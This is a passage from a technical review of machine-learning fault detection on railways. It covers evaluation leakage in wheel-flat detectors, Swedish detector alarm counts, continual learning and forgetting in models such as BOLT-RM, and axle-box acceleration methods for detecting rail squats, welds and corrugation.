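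Vieira and colleagues measured this effect for bearings. They trained a neural network on vibration from one set of bearings, then changed only the test data. On a data set from Paderborn University, the ROC area was 0.99 for repeat recordings of the training bearings under familiar conditions, 0.87 for the same bearings at a new combination of speed and load, and 0.54, barely better than guessing, for bearings the network had never seen. Holding out a speed or load is therefore not enough if the same components appear in both the training and test data.

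The mistake is common. In a check of 18 bearing studies from 2025, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All but one reported results above 97%. The size of the effect may differ between bearings on a test bench and railway wheels, but a model trained on wheels could use the same shortcut.

A sound test of a wheel detector would put all passages of a wheelset in either the training data or the test data. It would also keep each train passage together, because wheels on the same train share a speed, the weather and any sensor error. Training on earlier data and testing on later data shows how well the model performs with new seasons and wagons. Training on five detector sites and testing on the sixth, then repeating this for every site, shows whether the model depends on the track at one location. Researchers can also test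 the model on an unfamiliar condition, such as empty wagons or composite brake blocks, by removing that condition from training and testing on it with new wheelsets. In each case, they should set the threshold and any normalisation from the training data alone.

Studies should then report results for each condition, because an overall average can hide poor performance in one of them. If a detector finds 98% of the flats under 900 loaded wagons but only 50% of those under 100 empty ones, its overall recall is 93%. Studies should also give the sample size for the worst condition, because its low score may be partly due to chance. If a detector truly found 90% of flats in all 12 combinations of conditions, with 29 flat wheels in each, the worst group would typically show about 79% by chance.

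### What the Swedish alarm counts can show

Between January 2020 and July 2024, four Swedish detectors recorded 1,833,562 axle passages by steel wagons with Y25 bogies and cast-iron brake blocks. Nielsen and colleagues counted 2,092 ratio alarms (one per 876 passages) and 269 peak-load alarms (one per 6,816 passages).

These are alarm rates, which give little information about errors without inspection results. The false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if every ratio alarm was real, to about 0.114% per axle passage, if every one was false. Precision could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the counts contain no information about missed faults.

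Even the alarm rate depends on which passages are counted in the denominator. Almost all the ratio alarms must have come from empty wagons, because a loaded wagon would need a peak load of about 506 kN to reach the ratio limit. If half the passages were by empty wagons, the alarm rate for empty wagons was about 0.23%, twice the overall rate.

One damaged wheelset can trigger several alarms, so the number of alarms also doesn't give the number of damaged wheels. If every damaged wheelset triggered all four detectors on each empty run, 2,092 alarms would represent only 523 runs, and possibly far fewer wheelsets. Repeated alarms from the same wheelsets weaken comparisons between fleets. Wagons with NACO bogies, which have composite brake blocks, made 237,620 axle passages and triggered 14 peak-load alarms, compared with about 35 expected at the Y25 rate. The difference would be hard to explain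 by chance if the alarms were independent, but a few badly damaged Y25 wheelsets that passed the detectors repeatedly could have caused it. For ratio alarms, the gap between the two bogies (0.114% against 0.126%) would arise by chance about one time in ten even if all alarms were independent.

The counts also combine periods that are not comparable. The 150 kN minimum introduced in April 2023 removed many ratio alarms at Mellansjö, so the later drop there does not mean fewer wheels were damaged. Mellansjö and Hållsta, which had technical faults during the period, recorded more alarms than Degerbäcken and Skorped. Some of the extra alarms were probably false, but the counts cannot show how many.

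Inspecting 100 randomly chosen ratio alarms would give their precision, the share that are real, to within about ten percentage points. Certified staff already have to approve a wheel after a warning, so the railway would mainly need to link their findings to the alarms.

Missed faults are much harder to count than false alarms. In the example of one million passages, five faults are among about 999,000 unflagged wheels, so random checks would find one for roughly every 200,000 wheels inspected. Workshops could collect a cheaper sample during routine wheel turning if they measured each wheel before machining it and recorded the damage whether or not a detector had flagged the wheel.

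## Can a detector keep learning as traffic changes without forgetting?

Workshop records of this kind would also give a railway new training data, so a detector trained on one year's traffic could learn the next year's wagons, speeds and brake blocks. Researchers call this continual learning, which means updating a model as new data arrive while trying to keep what it learned before. The main obstacle is forgetting, where the model becomes less accurate on earlier operating conditions after training on newer ones.

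### Why a detector forgets

Suppose a detector flags any wheel whose peak acceleration exceeds a single learned threshold. In winter, trains run slowly. Healthy wheels peak at about 20 m/s² and wheels with flats at about 40 m/s², so training sets the threshold at 30 m/s². In summer, faster trains raise these peaks to 60 and 100 m/s². The old threshold would now flag every wheel, so training on summer data moves it to 80 m/s². When slow trains return, the detector misses every flat, because their 40 m/s² peaks are below the new threshold.

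A model that also takes train speed as an input could learn a threshold of 30 for slow trains and 80 for fast ones, but only if its training data include both. A neural network uses the same weights for all trains, so adjusting them for fast trains also changes its output for slow ones. Lourenço and colleagues illustrate this with a network that soon forgets the first of two tasks when it learns them one after the other, but retains both when the training mixes their data. The network therefore has enough capacity for both tasks, and the order of training causes the forgetting.

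Lourenço and colleagues consider keeping all past data and retraining from scratch too demanding in storage and time. Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data because it estimates which weights mattered most for earlier domains and penalises changes to them. Risca (2024), in *Lifelong Predictive Maintenance for Railway Fault Diagnosis*, cites its use for predicting faults in turbofan engines and lithium-ion batteries. For railway wheels, Risca and Lourenço's group in Porto has instead used experience replay, which mixes a small stored set of old cases into each update.

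### What to keep in the memory

Ideally, a model would minimise its error on the current domain plus its error on all earlier ones. The earlier data are no longer available, so replay substitutes the error on a small memory M:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ from Dₜ [ ℓ(y, h(x; θ)) ] + β · E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎ from M [ ℓ(y′, h(x′; θ)) ]

Here Dₜ is the current domain, x is a signal, y is its label, h(x; θ) is the prediction of a model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. E is the average, and β sets how much the old cases count. At β = 0 the model trains only on new data, and at a very large β it hardly learns the new domain.

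The memory can hold past cases as raw signals or in compressed form. An accelerometer record in the study by Mohammadi and colleagues has 70,000 values, whereas the autoencoder of Lourenço and colleagues reduces a record to 40 numbers. Compressed cases save space, but if the railway later retrains the network that compressed them, the stored numbers no longer match the numbers the retrained network produces.

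The choice of cases matters more. Reservoir sampling stores k passages at random, so that each of the n passages so far has the same chance, k/n, of being in memory. This works badly when faults are rare. With 100 faulty wheels in a million passages, a random memory of 800 would hold 0.08 faulty wheels on average, so it would usually contain none. Loss-based sampling keeps the cases on which the model's error exceeds a threshold. That should favour hard cases such as short flats, but it also favours wrongly labelled ones, because a healthy wheel recorded as faulty can also produce a large error.

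Each stored case also needs a label. A true label is available only after a workshop inspection. The model's own prediction can serve as the label immediately, but if it is wrong, every later update trains the model on the same mistake.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that a model can still forget even when it replays all past data. Learning the tasks with stronger signals first can help prevent this, but a railway cannot choose the order of the seasons.

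### BOLT-RM

Diogo Risca, Afonso Lourenço and Goreti Marreiros built BOLT-RM, the model in *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance*. It first turns each signal into an image called a Markov transition field. To do this, it sorts the signal's values into a fixed number of levels and counts how often each level follows each other level. The pixel in row i and column j shows how likely the signal is to move from its level at time i to its level at time j. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, then classifies the image.

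When a new domain arrives, BOLT-RM adds another small network and leaves the old ones unchanged, so new training cannot overwrite them. The new network trains on up to five domains, favouring those on which the whole ensemble does worst. The chance of choosing a domain is proportional to the exponential of its average loss, so a domain with a loss of 1.0 is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with a loss of 0.1. To classify a passage, BOLT-RM averages the outputs of all networks that trained on its domain. This requires knowing which domain the passage belongs to. The season is known from the calendar, but a new type of wagon may not fit any known domain.

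The test used simulated freight and passenger trains in ten successive domains, made up of five kinds of season that each occurred twice:

- a peak season with fast trains
- an off-peak season with slower trains
- a summer boom with fast, fully loaded trains
- a winter slump with the slowest trains, never completely full
- a balanced season at medium speeds

After all ten, BOLT-RM had an average accuracy of 93%, compared with 54% for an "isolated" model that trained only on the current domain.

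This gap shows the benefit of training on several seasons together, particularly when each network passes over its data only once. It does not measure protection against forgetting, because the isolated model did not forget either. Its accuracy was 54% both just after learning each domain and at the end, and its forgetting score was zero. The isolated model seems to have been a separate network for each season. A comparison with a single network updated season after season would have tested forgetting better.

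The 93% also measures accuracy on seasons that have already passed. Average accuracy just after BOLT-RM had learned each domain was only 73%, and replay in later seasons raised it. A railway needs the detector to work during the season itself, so 73% is closer to the accuracy it would get in a new kind of season.

The researchers also varied the number of domains on which each new network could train:

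| Maximum domains per update | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after all ten seasons | 78% | 93% | 83% | 95% |
| Accuracy just after learning each season | 62% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Forgetting score | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.002 |

Training on everything gave the best final accuracy, but the study recommends five domains because training is much faster. Oddly, eight domains did worse than both five and ten. With eight, the model lost its accuracy on the second summer season in the final update. The results for different ways of choosing domains were also odd. Choosing only the hardest domains gave 93%, and an even mix of hard and easy ones gave 85%. The two 90/10 mixtures gave 77% and 73%, although one of them was almost all hard domains and should have scored close to 93%. These jumps suggest that accuracy varies a lot between runs.

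The main results come from the best of ten runs with different settings. In two of the other runs, accuracy dropped notably in the second peak season. If the researchers picked the best run by its test scores, 93% is too high an estimate for a railway that has to choose its settings before the next season.

### Memories of 200 and 800 cases

The detector of Lourenço and colleagues does not need information about the domain. It uses a variational autoencoder to compress each vibration record into a probability distribution described by 20 averages and 20 spreads, then classifies the compressed vibration and rail strain with boosted decision trees.

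In the earlier comparison of inputs, a detector using only strain under the wheels was more accurate than one that also used the compressed vibration. In a separate test, the learned features scored 95%, against 72% for hand-made features such as averages and dominant frequencies. That test shows that the learned features are better than simple statistics of the same signal, but not that a detector with a strain gauge needs them.

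The continual-learning test compared full retraining on all data with four kinds of replay, each with a memory of 200 or 800 cases. The table gives the loss on old domains after later training and the shortfall against a model trained on all domains together. Lower is better for both, and each pair of numbers is for memories of 200 and 800 cases.

| Update method | Loss on old domains | Shortfall against joint training |
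|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.012 / 0.004 | 0.010 / 0.011 |
| Random memory, true labels | 0.013 / 0.022 | 0.109 / 0.063 |
| Loss-based memory, true labels | 0.008 / 0.002 | 0.219 / 0.304 |
| Random memory, predicted labels | 0.117 / 0.114 | 0.199 / 0.103 |
| Loss-based memory, predicted labels | 0.116 / 0.124 | 0.364 / 0.186 |

Forgetting depended most on the source of the labels. With true labels, replay lost at most 0.022 on old domains, but with the model's own predictions as labels it lost about 0.12, whatever the size of the memory. The real losses may be twice as large, because the printed formula adds up the losses over all pairs of an old and a later domain, then divides by twice the number of pairs. If the researchers calculated it that way, the average loss with predicted labels was 0.23 to 0.25.

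The loss-based memory with true labels forgot least, but its shortfall of 0.22 to 0.30 was far larger than that of the random memory. It kept its old accuracy partly by learning less from new data, and it learned even less with the larger memory. The study reports that loss-based replay transferred best to new domains, with scores of 0.24 to 0.31, but a high transfer score probably reflects poor learning. By the study's printed formula, a positive score means that performance on a domain was higher before training on it than after. The eight replay results also rank in almost the same order on transfer as on shortfall.

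Full retraining worked best overall, and storage is a weak argument against it on a railway. At four bytes per value, a million compressed records of 40 numbers take 160 MB, and boosted trees train quickly on records that small. Even a million raw records of 70,000 values would take 280 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. A railway would run out of true labels long before it ran out of space, so it would gain more from recording what workshops find than from choosing more carefully which 800 cases to keep.

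### How far simulated seasons can be trusted

Both studies tested only simulated trains. Lourenço and colleagues call their work preliminary and say it needs testing on real track. In both studies, every damaged train was fully loaded, as Risca's thesis confirms, so a model could classify a light train as healthy without using any sign of damage. Neither study tested whether its model did this.

This shortcut could work in some domains and fail in others because loads vary by season. In winter, healthy trains are never completely full, so a full load would always indicate damage. In summer, healthy trains are full too, so load doesn't distinguish them from damaged ones. A model that had learned the shortcut in winter would raise false alarms in summer, and training on summer data would remove the shortcut. Some of the measured forgetting could then be the loss of a rule the model should never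 have learned.

Risca's thesis, which tested an earlier version of BOLT-RM, gives some evidence that the shortcut does not fully explain the model's performance. In the first summer season, when load could not help, 98% of the alarms were correct and the model found 99% of the damaged cases. The second summer was worse, at 79% and 84%. The second winter, when the shortcut should have made the task easiest, had the lowest precision of all ten seasons, with 62% of alarms correct, although the model found 98% of the damaged cases.

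A precision of 62% means that the model flagged about 7% of healthy passages if a tenth of all passages were damaged, and about 60% if half were. Either rate would be far too high for daily traffic. Neither BOLT-RM nor the method of Lourenço and colleagues has a published false alarm rate for each season, and their headline accuracies depend just as much on the share of damaged passages. The thesis lists 2,712 healthy and 280 damaged cases for its freight train. If a test season kept that mixture, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate, the same as the average accuracy of the model in the thesis.

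### When a detector learns a fault as normal

Forgetting makes a detector worse on traffic it once handled. Adaptation can also teach the detector to treat a growing fault as normal.

Suppose an operator keeps a running baseline of the dynamic load for each wheel and moves it 5% of the way towards the newest reading every day. An alarm sounds when a reading is 20 kN above the baseline. If polygonisation adds 0.2 kN to the load each day, the baseline rises too, and the gap between them settles at 0.2 × 0.95/0.05 = 3.8 kN. After a year the load has risen by 73 kN without an alarm.

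A sudden wheel flat that adds 60 kN would trigger the alarm at once. But if the wheel stayed in service, the baseline would rise to match, and the alarm would stop after about three weeks even with the flat still there. Delays this long do happen, as with the coal car in the Nebraska derailment.

How much of a fault a baseline absorbs depends on which wheels supply its data. One polygonised wheel among thousands hardly changes a fleet-wide baseline, but the baseline can absorb the fault if many wheels wear together, as they did on the Stockholm metro line. A replay memory with predicted labels carries a similar risk, because a model that classifies early wear as healthy will store it as healthy examples and train on them again.

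Experiments on other machines show that a detector that keeps adapting can learn to treat a fault as normal. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) compares methods on test facilities that pump mixtures of air and liquid through pipes. One method recalculates the average and spread of a network's internal values from each new batch of data, so if much of the batch is faulty, the fault becomes part of the baseline. For a gradual air leak, this method had an F1 score of 0.36, against 0.62 for a model that did not adapt. Accuracy was 81% for both, so it did not reveal the difference. For a fault that diverted the flow, however, the same method raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.51.

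Sun and Fink's own method adapts only to changes in the machine's settings. An autoencoder learns normal behaviour and is then frozen. A small second network receives the control variables, such as the air and water flow rates, and uses them to correct the autoencoder's predictions. This network never receives the pressures and other readings that would reveal a fault, so it is less likely to learn to treat a fault as normal. The method scored 0.76 on the air leak and 0.69 on the diverted flow.

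For wheels, the control variables would be speed and mean load, which damage should affect much less than it affects peak load. But this type of method can correct only for measured conditions. The seasonal pattern in Sweden's fibre-optic detectors has an unknown cause, so the method could not remove it unless that cause varied with speed or load.

Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, measured the trade-off on much more realistic data, using 162 years of temperature records from 45 ship motors. On some ships, maintenance crews had changed the cooling, and in one example the temperatures shifted by about 7 degrees relative to the model's predictions. The researchers inserted 1,000 simulated overheating faults into the records and added a correction that learns such shifts. They also reversed the real shifts to simulate motors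 that ran hotter than before.

| Change in motor temperature | Method | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter (simulated) | No adaptation | 189 | 58 |
| Hotter (simulated) | Adaptation | 4–10 | 95 |
| Cooler (real) | No adaptation | 4 | 68 |
| Cooler (real) | Adaptation | 4–9 | 30 |

When the motors ran hotter, adaptation removed almost all the false alarms, but missed faults rose from 58 to 95. The adapted model may have learned to treat some faults as normal, but the rise could also have other causes. A hotter motor reaches the failure temperature sooner, which leaves less time to detect the fault. Without adaptation, the higher readings also push more real faults over the threshold. When the motors ran cooler, the old model predicted temperatures that were too high and missed some faults, and adaptation cut the misses by more than half.

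Tveten and Stakkeland consider a masked fault the worst outcome, so their correction ignores the most recent data. This works if faults develop faster than drift. Their faults develop within hours, and they count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. Wheel flats fit this pattern because they form in seconds, but polygonisation and shelling can grow for months, as slowly as a fleet changes its brake blocks. In the polygonisation example, a 30-day delay would widen the gap from 3.8 to 9.8 kN, still well below the alarm limit. Reaching 20 kN would take a delay of more than 80 days, which would leave the detector working with an outdated baseline.

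Fixed reference points are a safer defence against slow faults. A wheel's first readings after reprofiling can serve as a baseline that does not change with later readings. A fixed force limit can also run alongside the adaptive model. In the motor study, a fixed limit of 130 °C caught every fault, but it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before failure, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the adaptive methods. The 350 kN stop limit could do the same for wheels, catching, though late, faults that the adaptive model has learned to treat as normal.

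### Tests on field data

Field tests of continual learning in railways seem to cover equipment other than wheels in ordinary traffic. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Gama and Ribeiro, 2022) provides sensor records from the air compressors of metro trains in Porto for testing online methods. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) also uses live data from a Portuguese metro operator. Compressors are an easier case in one respect, because the railway soon learns that a fault was real. A metro train with a failed compressor has to leave service at once, while a wheel with a flat can run for weeks before anyone measures it.

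Two railway systems that Lourenço and colleagues cite avoid part of the problem. One detects defects in overhead-line fittings, selects the images most worth labelling and adds them to its training data. A wheel detector could choose passages for workshop inspection in the same way. The other system compares each new wheel signal with stored examples and ranks the most unusual passages. It does not use a deep network, so new data cannot overwrite network weights.

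Outside railways, *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026) describes a method that stores cases collected before the model goes into use and reuses them in every later update. The method was competitive with or better than other methods in most tests under unfamiliar loads, but the faults in those tests were deliberately introduced. For a railway, the equivalent of the stored cases would be a set of wheels that workshops had measured in every season and under every type of wagon.

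The railway should keep some of these wheels out of training so that it can check each updated model on old traffic before using it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for tests on both old and new data and a saved copy of every version. Sweden's detector records from 2020 to 2024 cover several winters and would allow a first trial. Researchers could update one model season by season, retrain another on all past data and leave a third unchanged, then compare their missed-fault and false alarm rates for each season. They could also add slowly growing simulated faults to the records of healthy wheels to see how large a fault grows before each model detects it.

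## How reliable is rail-defect detection from moving trains?

An accelerometer on a train stays on the same axle, but the rail, sleepers, ground and train speed vary along the route. A wayside detector records different trains on the same piece of track. One run with an on-board accelerometer can therefore cover more operating conditions than a wayside detector records in a year.

### What the accelerometer records

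A wheel rolling over a squat causes an impact similar to that of a wheel flat. The contact force drops briefly, and the impact that follows produces a sharp peak at the axle box. Pieringer, Stangl and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic monitoring of rail faults in the German railway network*, simulated this for a German noise measurement car at 80 km/h. Wider squats gave higher and broader peaks, while depth had less effect. The main frequencies hardly changed with the size of the squat, because the impact makes the wheelset ring at its natural frequencies. These frequencies are therefore a useful sign of an impact, but the pattern is specific to one type of wheelset.

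At a poor weld, the rail may dip along a metre or more of its length, or its surface may have a squat. In *On Board Monitoring for Railway Infrastructure Condition Assessment*, a thesis written with Swiss Federal Railways, Hoelzl (2023) finds the dip by integrating the acceleration twice to get the rail's height. Squats show up in higher-frequency vibration. Over one damaged weld, the acceleration peaked at 200 m/s² vertically and 600 m/s² sideways, whereas most welds gave vertical peaks below 100 m/s². A perfect weld is hard to tell from plain rail.

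Corrugation is a regular ripple along the rail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of rail short pitch corrugation using the time-frequency features*, studied ripples with wavelengths of 20 to 80 mm and heights of some tens of micrometres. A ripple causes vibration at a frequency equal to the train's speed divided by the wavelength, so a 28.7 mm ripple gives 774 Hz at 80 km/h and 1,065 Hz at 110 km/h. The rail itself resonates at about 1,000 and 1,180 Hz. In the simulations, vertical vibration around 1,000 Hz was very weak below 90 km/h and strongest at 110 km/h, so a detector relying on it could miss the same ripple on a slower train. Acceleration along the track was more dependable, responding between 700 and 1,600 Hz at every speed from 80 to 200 km/h.

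A broken rail with an open gap should produce an impact like the one at an insulated joint, which electrically separates two rails. A break that stays closed may leave the running surface level and produce little vibration. Both are inferences from mechanics, because the field tests below cover squats, welds and corrugation and give no hit rate for broken rails. To be detected, any defect must lie in the strip of rail that the wheel touches.

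### Correcting for speed

Tysland, Lau and Ursin (2026), in *A Study of the Relationship Between Train Speed and Acceleration Amplitude*, measured the effect of speed on the Norwegian network. They used 56 passages by one track-recording vehicle over two insulated joints, at 35 to 130 km/h. The fitted curve for vertical vibration, with v in km/h, was:

a(v) = 0.00000654v² + 0.00135v + 0.00567

As speed rises 3.7-fold, from 35 to 130 km/h, the curve a(v) rises 4.8-fold. Dividing each reading by a(v) should give about 1 at any speed, so a higher value suggests that the joint has changed.

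A simpler correction multiplies the signal by v₀/v, where v₀ is a reference speed. *Rail Surface Defect Detection and Severity Analysis using CNNs*, a German Aerospace Center study by Jahan, Lähns and colleagues, uses v₀ = 60 km/h. This correction assumes that vibration is proportional to speed. If vibration instead followed the Norwegian curve, the corrected reading for the same joint would be about 29% higher at 130 km/h than at 35 km/h. Correcting with the fitted Norwegian curve avoids that error, but the curve may not hold for another vehicle or kind of defect.

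Scatter remains after both corrections. Speed explained 40% of the variation in vertical vibration at one Norwegian joint and 50% at the other, but only 28% and 33% of the variation in vibration along the track. Photographs from June 2025 showed no obvious damage to either joint, but the researchers had no regular record of the joints' condition, so they could not separate wear from other causes. Some readings, mainly those along the track, fell after rail grinding, but the trend was weak.

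Scaling a signal's amplitude does not change its timing. Jahan and colleagues cut their signals into windows of 1,000 samples, which cover about 0.63 m of track at 60 km/h and 1.26 m at 120 km/h. At the higher speed, a squat fills half as much of the window and a ripple has twice the frequency. Resampling the signal by distance would line up the ripples across speeds, but it would shift the wheel and rail resonances, which have fixed frequencies.

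Adding speed as an input raised the best model's F1 score only from 0.479 to 0.486 in Hoelzl's weld study. For an earlier classifier in the same thesis, normalising the data by speed was one of the changes that helped most, so the benefit of accounting for speed depends on what the other features already contain.

### Wheels, vehicles and track

A damaged wheel can produce signals like those from a damaged rail, but its impacts recur along the whole route, while a rail defect affects every wheel at the same place. Li and colleagues therefore count how many signals show corrugation at the same spot. They measured acceleration in two directions on two wheelsets over three runs, which gave 12 signals for each rail. They treated corrugation as certain if all 12 signals showed it, and as highly likely if more than half did.

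Voting works less well for small defects, which some wheels may barely touch. *Detection of Rail Surface Defects Based on Axle Box Acceleration Measurements* (Phusakulkajorn, Hendriks and colleagues, 2024) describes a small defect on the Iron Ore Line that the method missed. The defect did not always stand out in the signals from four wheelsets over two runs. The German car instead reduces interference by using measuring wheels that have no brakes and get special maintenance to keep them smooth. Ordinary passenger trains do not have such wheels.

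Trains in daily service may not have sensors that sample fast enough to detect some rail defects. The Swiss measuring vehicle in Hoelzl's thesis records 24,000 samples a second, but the Swiss passenger train records only 1,000, which cannot represent vibration above 500 Hz. Li and colleagues' corrugation band starts at 700 Hz, and Phusakulkajorn and colleagues look for defects between 200 and 2,000 Hz. A detector developed on a measuring vehicle could therefore miss most of the vibration it relies on when used on trains in daily service.

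Track stiffness changes the shape of the impact. In the German simulations, softer rail pads (the layers between rail and sleeper) gave a higher and narrower first peak. Pad stiffness affected vibration strength mainly below 1,000 Hz. On the real track, the left and right rails responded quite differently to the same test, so a single stiffness value cannot describe even one location.

Rough track can also hide an impact. *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* (2026) describes axle-bearing sensors that detect when a wheel runs over an object. In a shunting yard, a classical method was 88.6% accurate and a deep-learning method was 99.6% accurate. On worn or poorly maintained track, only very large events stood out from the background.

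A relative threshold adapts to the background vibration. Li and colleagues flag a 10 m section if its vibration energy exceeds 1.25 times the average for the whole measured stretch. After grinding had smoothed the line between Assen and Groningen, the same rule detected very light corrugation. However, if most of a line were corrugated, the average would rise and few sections would exceed the threshold. Li and colleagues chose the factor of 1.25 by trial and error and checked the method in detail at two places already known to be corrugated, so the rate of false alarms elsewhere is unknown.

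### Squats on real track

Pieringer and colleagues trained a classifier on 18,427 spectrograms, which are plots of a signal's strength at each frequency over time. Some came from simulation and others from a particularly bad track at a shunting yard in Munich. They tested the classifier on three severe and four light squats, leaving each squat out of the training data when testing on it. The classifier recognised all 28 passages over severe squats and 27 of the 31 (87%) over light ones.

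Those 59 passages came from only seven squats, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on others. The researchers also discarded passages at speeds more than 5% above or below 80 km/h, so the effect of speed remains untested. The railway had bolted an emergency connector to the rail at one of the severe squats before the runs, which may have altered the signal there.

The classifier also flagged worn insulated joints as squats. On two 250 m test sections, it flagged four other places where a visual inspection had found nothing, or eight per kilometre. All four had acceleration peaks below 40 m/s², so Pieringer and colleagues suggest discarding alarms that weak. They chose this limit after seeing the alarms, and it needs to be tested on other track to find out how many light squats it would also discard.

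A follow-up thesis, *Detection of rail squats from axle box acceleration*, tried other ways of preparing the signal on the same data and added neural networks. Higher hit rates often came with more false alarms, and in those cases the algorithm failed on new data. Joints remained hard to distinguish from squats.

Dutch results look better. Molodova et al. (2014) reported that their method found every moderate and severe squat between Groningen and Assen without a false alarm, and 78% of small surface defects. It detects bursts of energy in a wavelet spectrum, without a neural network. Phusakulkajorn (2025), in *AI Solutions for Maintenance Decision Support in Railway Infrastructure*, raised the detection of light squats from 78–85% with traditional methods to more than 93%, on Dutch and Swedish measurements. That method uses a spiking neural network, which passes information as short pulses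 through connections whose strengths (synaptic weights) vary with time.

The test on the Iron Ore Line shows how the choice of inspected track can affect detection rates. A train measured about 400 km, and researchers inspected five places on foot. They chose the first two without looking at the acceleration data and found eight defects in just over 2 km. They chose the other three because data from the first run indicated defects there, and found 51 in about 1.5 km. The method detected all squats and all other moderate and severe defects at the five places. However, most of those defects were on track that the method had helped select, so the result could overstate the detection rate on the rest of the line.

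The concentration of defects at the selected places is still useful evidence that the signal can direct inspectors to bad track, but it does not give a false alarm rate. The method also flagged every insulated joint and some welds. Phusakulkajorn and colleagues argue that a flagged weld is probably deteriorating, so maintenance staff need not separate weld faults from other defects. But even a healthy insulated joint produces an impact by design, so a railway would have to use its own track records to remove joints from the alarms.

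### When the labels are wrong

Jahan and colleagues used a Dutch measurement train that recorded acceleration and photographs of the rail at the same moment. Experts marked defects in the pictures, and these labels then served to train a network on the acceleration. The network first separated damaged from intact rail and then graded the damage. Its results on the test windows were:

| Label from the photographs | Windows | Judged intact |
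|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,959 | 1,861 (95%) |
| Low severity | 2,405 | 141 (6%) |
| Medium severity | 153 | 21 (14%) |
| Heavy severity | 45 | 7 (16%) |

The network missed heavy defects more often than light ones, probably because only 228 of the 22,810 windows in the data set showed heavy damage. It also wrongly flagged 5% of the intact windows as defective. A kilometre of rail contains about 1,500 windows, so the network would raise nearly 80 false alarms per kilometre. These results exclude the hardest cases, welds and joints, which the researchers had removed from the data.

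The windows came from about 1,100 labelled defects, roughly 12 per defect. Jahan and colleagues do not say whether they kept all windows from the same defect together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the error rates for new defects could be higher than reported.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real squats. A second network, trained on the photographs, found 59 of the 83 labelled squats and marked 19 others that had no label. Several of these looked like real squats that the experts had overlooked. If all 19 were real, the camera network's precision would rise from 76% to 100% and its recall from 71% to 76%. Missing labels would also affect the acceleration network, because an unlabelled squat counts as intact rail in both its training and its test.

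### Swiss welds and the experts' verdict

Hoelzl first trained classifiers on about 380,000 examples, labelled automatically from photographs, to sort signals into plain rail, welds, insulated joints and surface defects. The classifiers' average accuracy was 62 to 71%. Insulated joints were fairly easy to recognise, but welds and surface defects were not. A model that recognised more than 80% of the welds also classed many surface defects as welds.

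The thesis then examined damaged welds. Each weld received an outlier score, and those in the top 2% by vertical peak acceleration counted as "strong" outliers. Expert railway staff judged photographs of 1,491 of the unusual welds. They confirmed damage in 83 of 793 strong outliers (about 10%) and 42 of 698 weaker ones (about 6%), although the thesis gives the first percentage as around 12%. Among the welds with the highest scores, they confirmed damage in about 22%.

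The outlier score also missed much of the known damage. Of the 688 damaged welds in the final data set, which included those recorded by ordinary inspections, 368 (53%) had low outlier scores. Some of these probably had internal flaws that ultrasound can find but that barely affect the wheel. In other cases, the damage record may have been matched to the wrong weld, because the railway's defect database gave a wrong position for 244 of the 544 records that the researchers linked to welds.

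The best model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), used 15 vibration features and speed. It flagged 44% of damaged welds and 2% of healthy ones, and 55% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 95%, but a model that flagged nothing would score about the same, because these rates imply that only about one test example in 20 was damaged.

Labelling errors were again part of the problem. Hoelzl treated every weld without a recorded fault as healthy, yet photographs showed visible damage on some of the flagged "healthy" welds. Defects can also be recorded late. One weld's vibration rose steadily from October 2020 to November 2021, but experts recorded the defect only in June 2022, more than a year after the signal had crossed the alarm thresholds. A comparison with the database in 2021 would have counted this early warning as a false alarm. This is a single, selected example,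 so it doesn't show how many other flagged welds were on the way to failure.

### Eight stages of a synthetic test

In *Transformer-Based Indirect Structural Health Monitoring of Rail Infrastructure*, Ma, Flanigan and colleagues (2025) report that they could not consistently detect small defects, despite collecting extensive data from six accelerometers on a train. Real track has too many unknowns to show which ones cause a model to fail, so they built artificial signals that made detection harder in eight stages.

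The first stage is a two-second sine wave with random noise. One signal in ten contains an anomaly, either a single spike or a short shift in level. To simulate a change of speed, the second stage multiplies the wave's frequency and amplitude partway through by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Later stages add more channels, noise that grows partway through, and anomalies that are more likely on some channels than others. The seventh adds short bursts of high-frequency vibration, and the eighth adds regular impulses.

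All five models learn to reconstruct or relate parts of a signal. The LSTM encoder-decoder processes it step by step, and the CNN autoencoder detects local shapes. MSCRED models how channels vary together. The Anomaly Transformer and Ma and colleagues' model use attention, which weighs how strongly each moment relates to the others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Stage | LSTM | CNN | MSCRED | Anomaly Transformer | Proposed model |
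|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic signal | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| 2. Speed variation | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| 3. Two channels | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| 4. More variable noise | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.944 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| 5. Six channels | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| 6. Uneven anomalies | 0.854 | 0.857 | 0.920 | 0.981 | 0.971 |
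| 7. High-frequency bursts | 0.693 | 0.732 | 0.782 | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| 8. Regular impulses | 0.667 | 0.684 | 0.773 | 0.851 | 0.815 |

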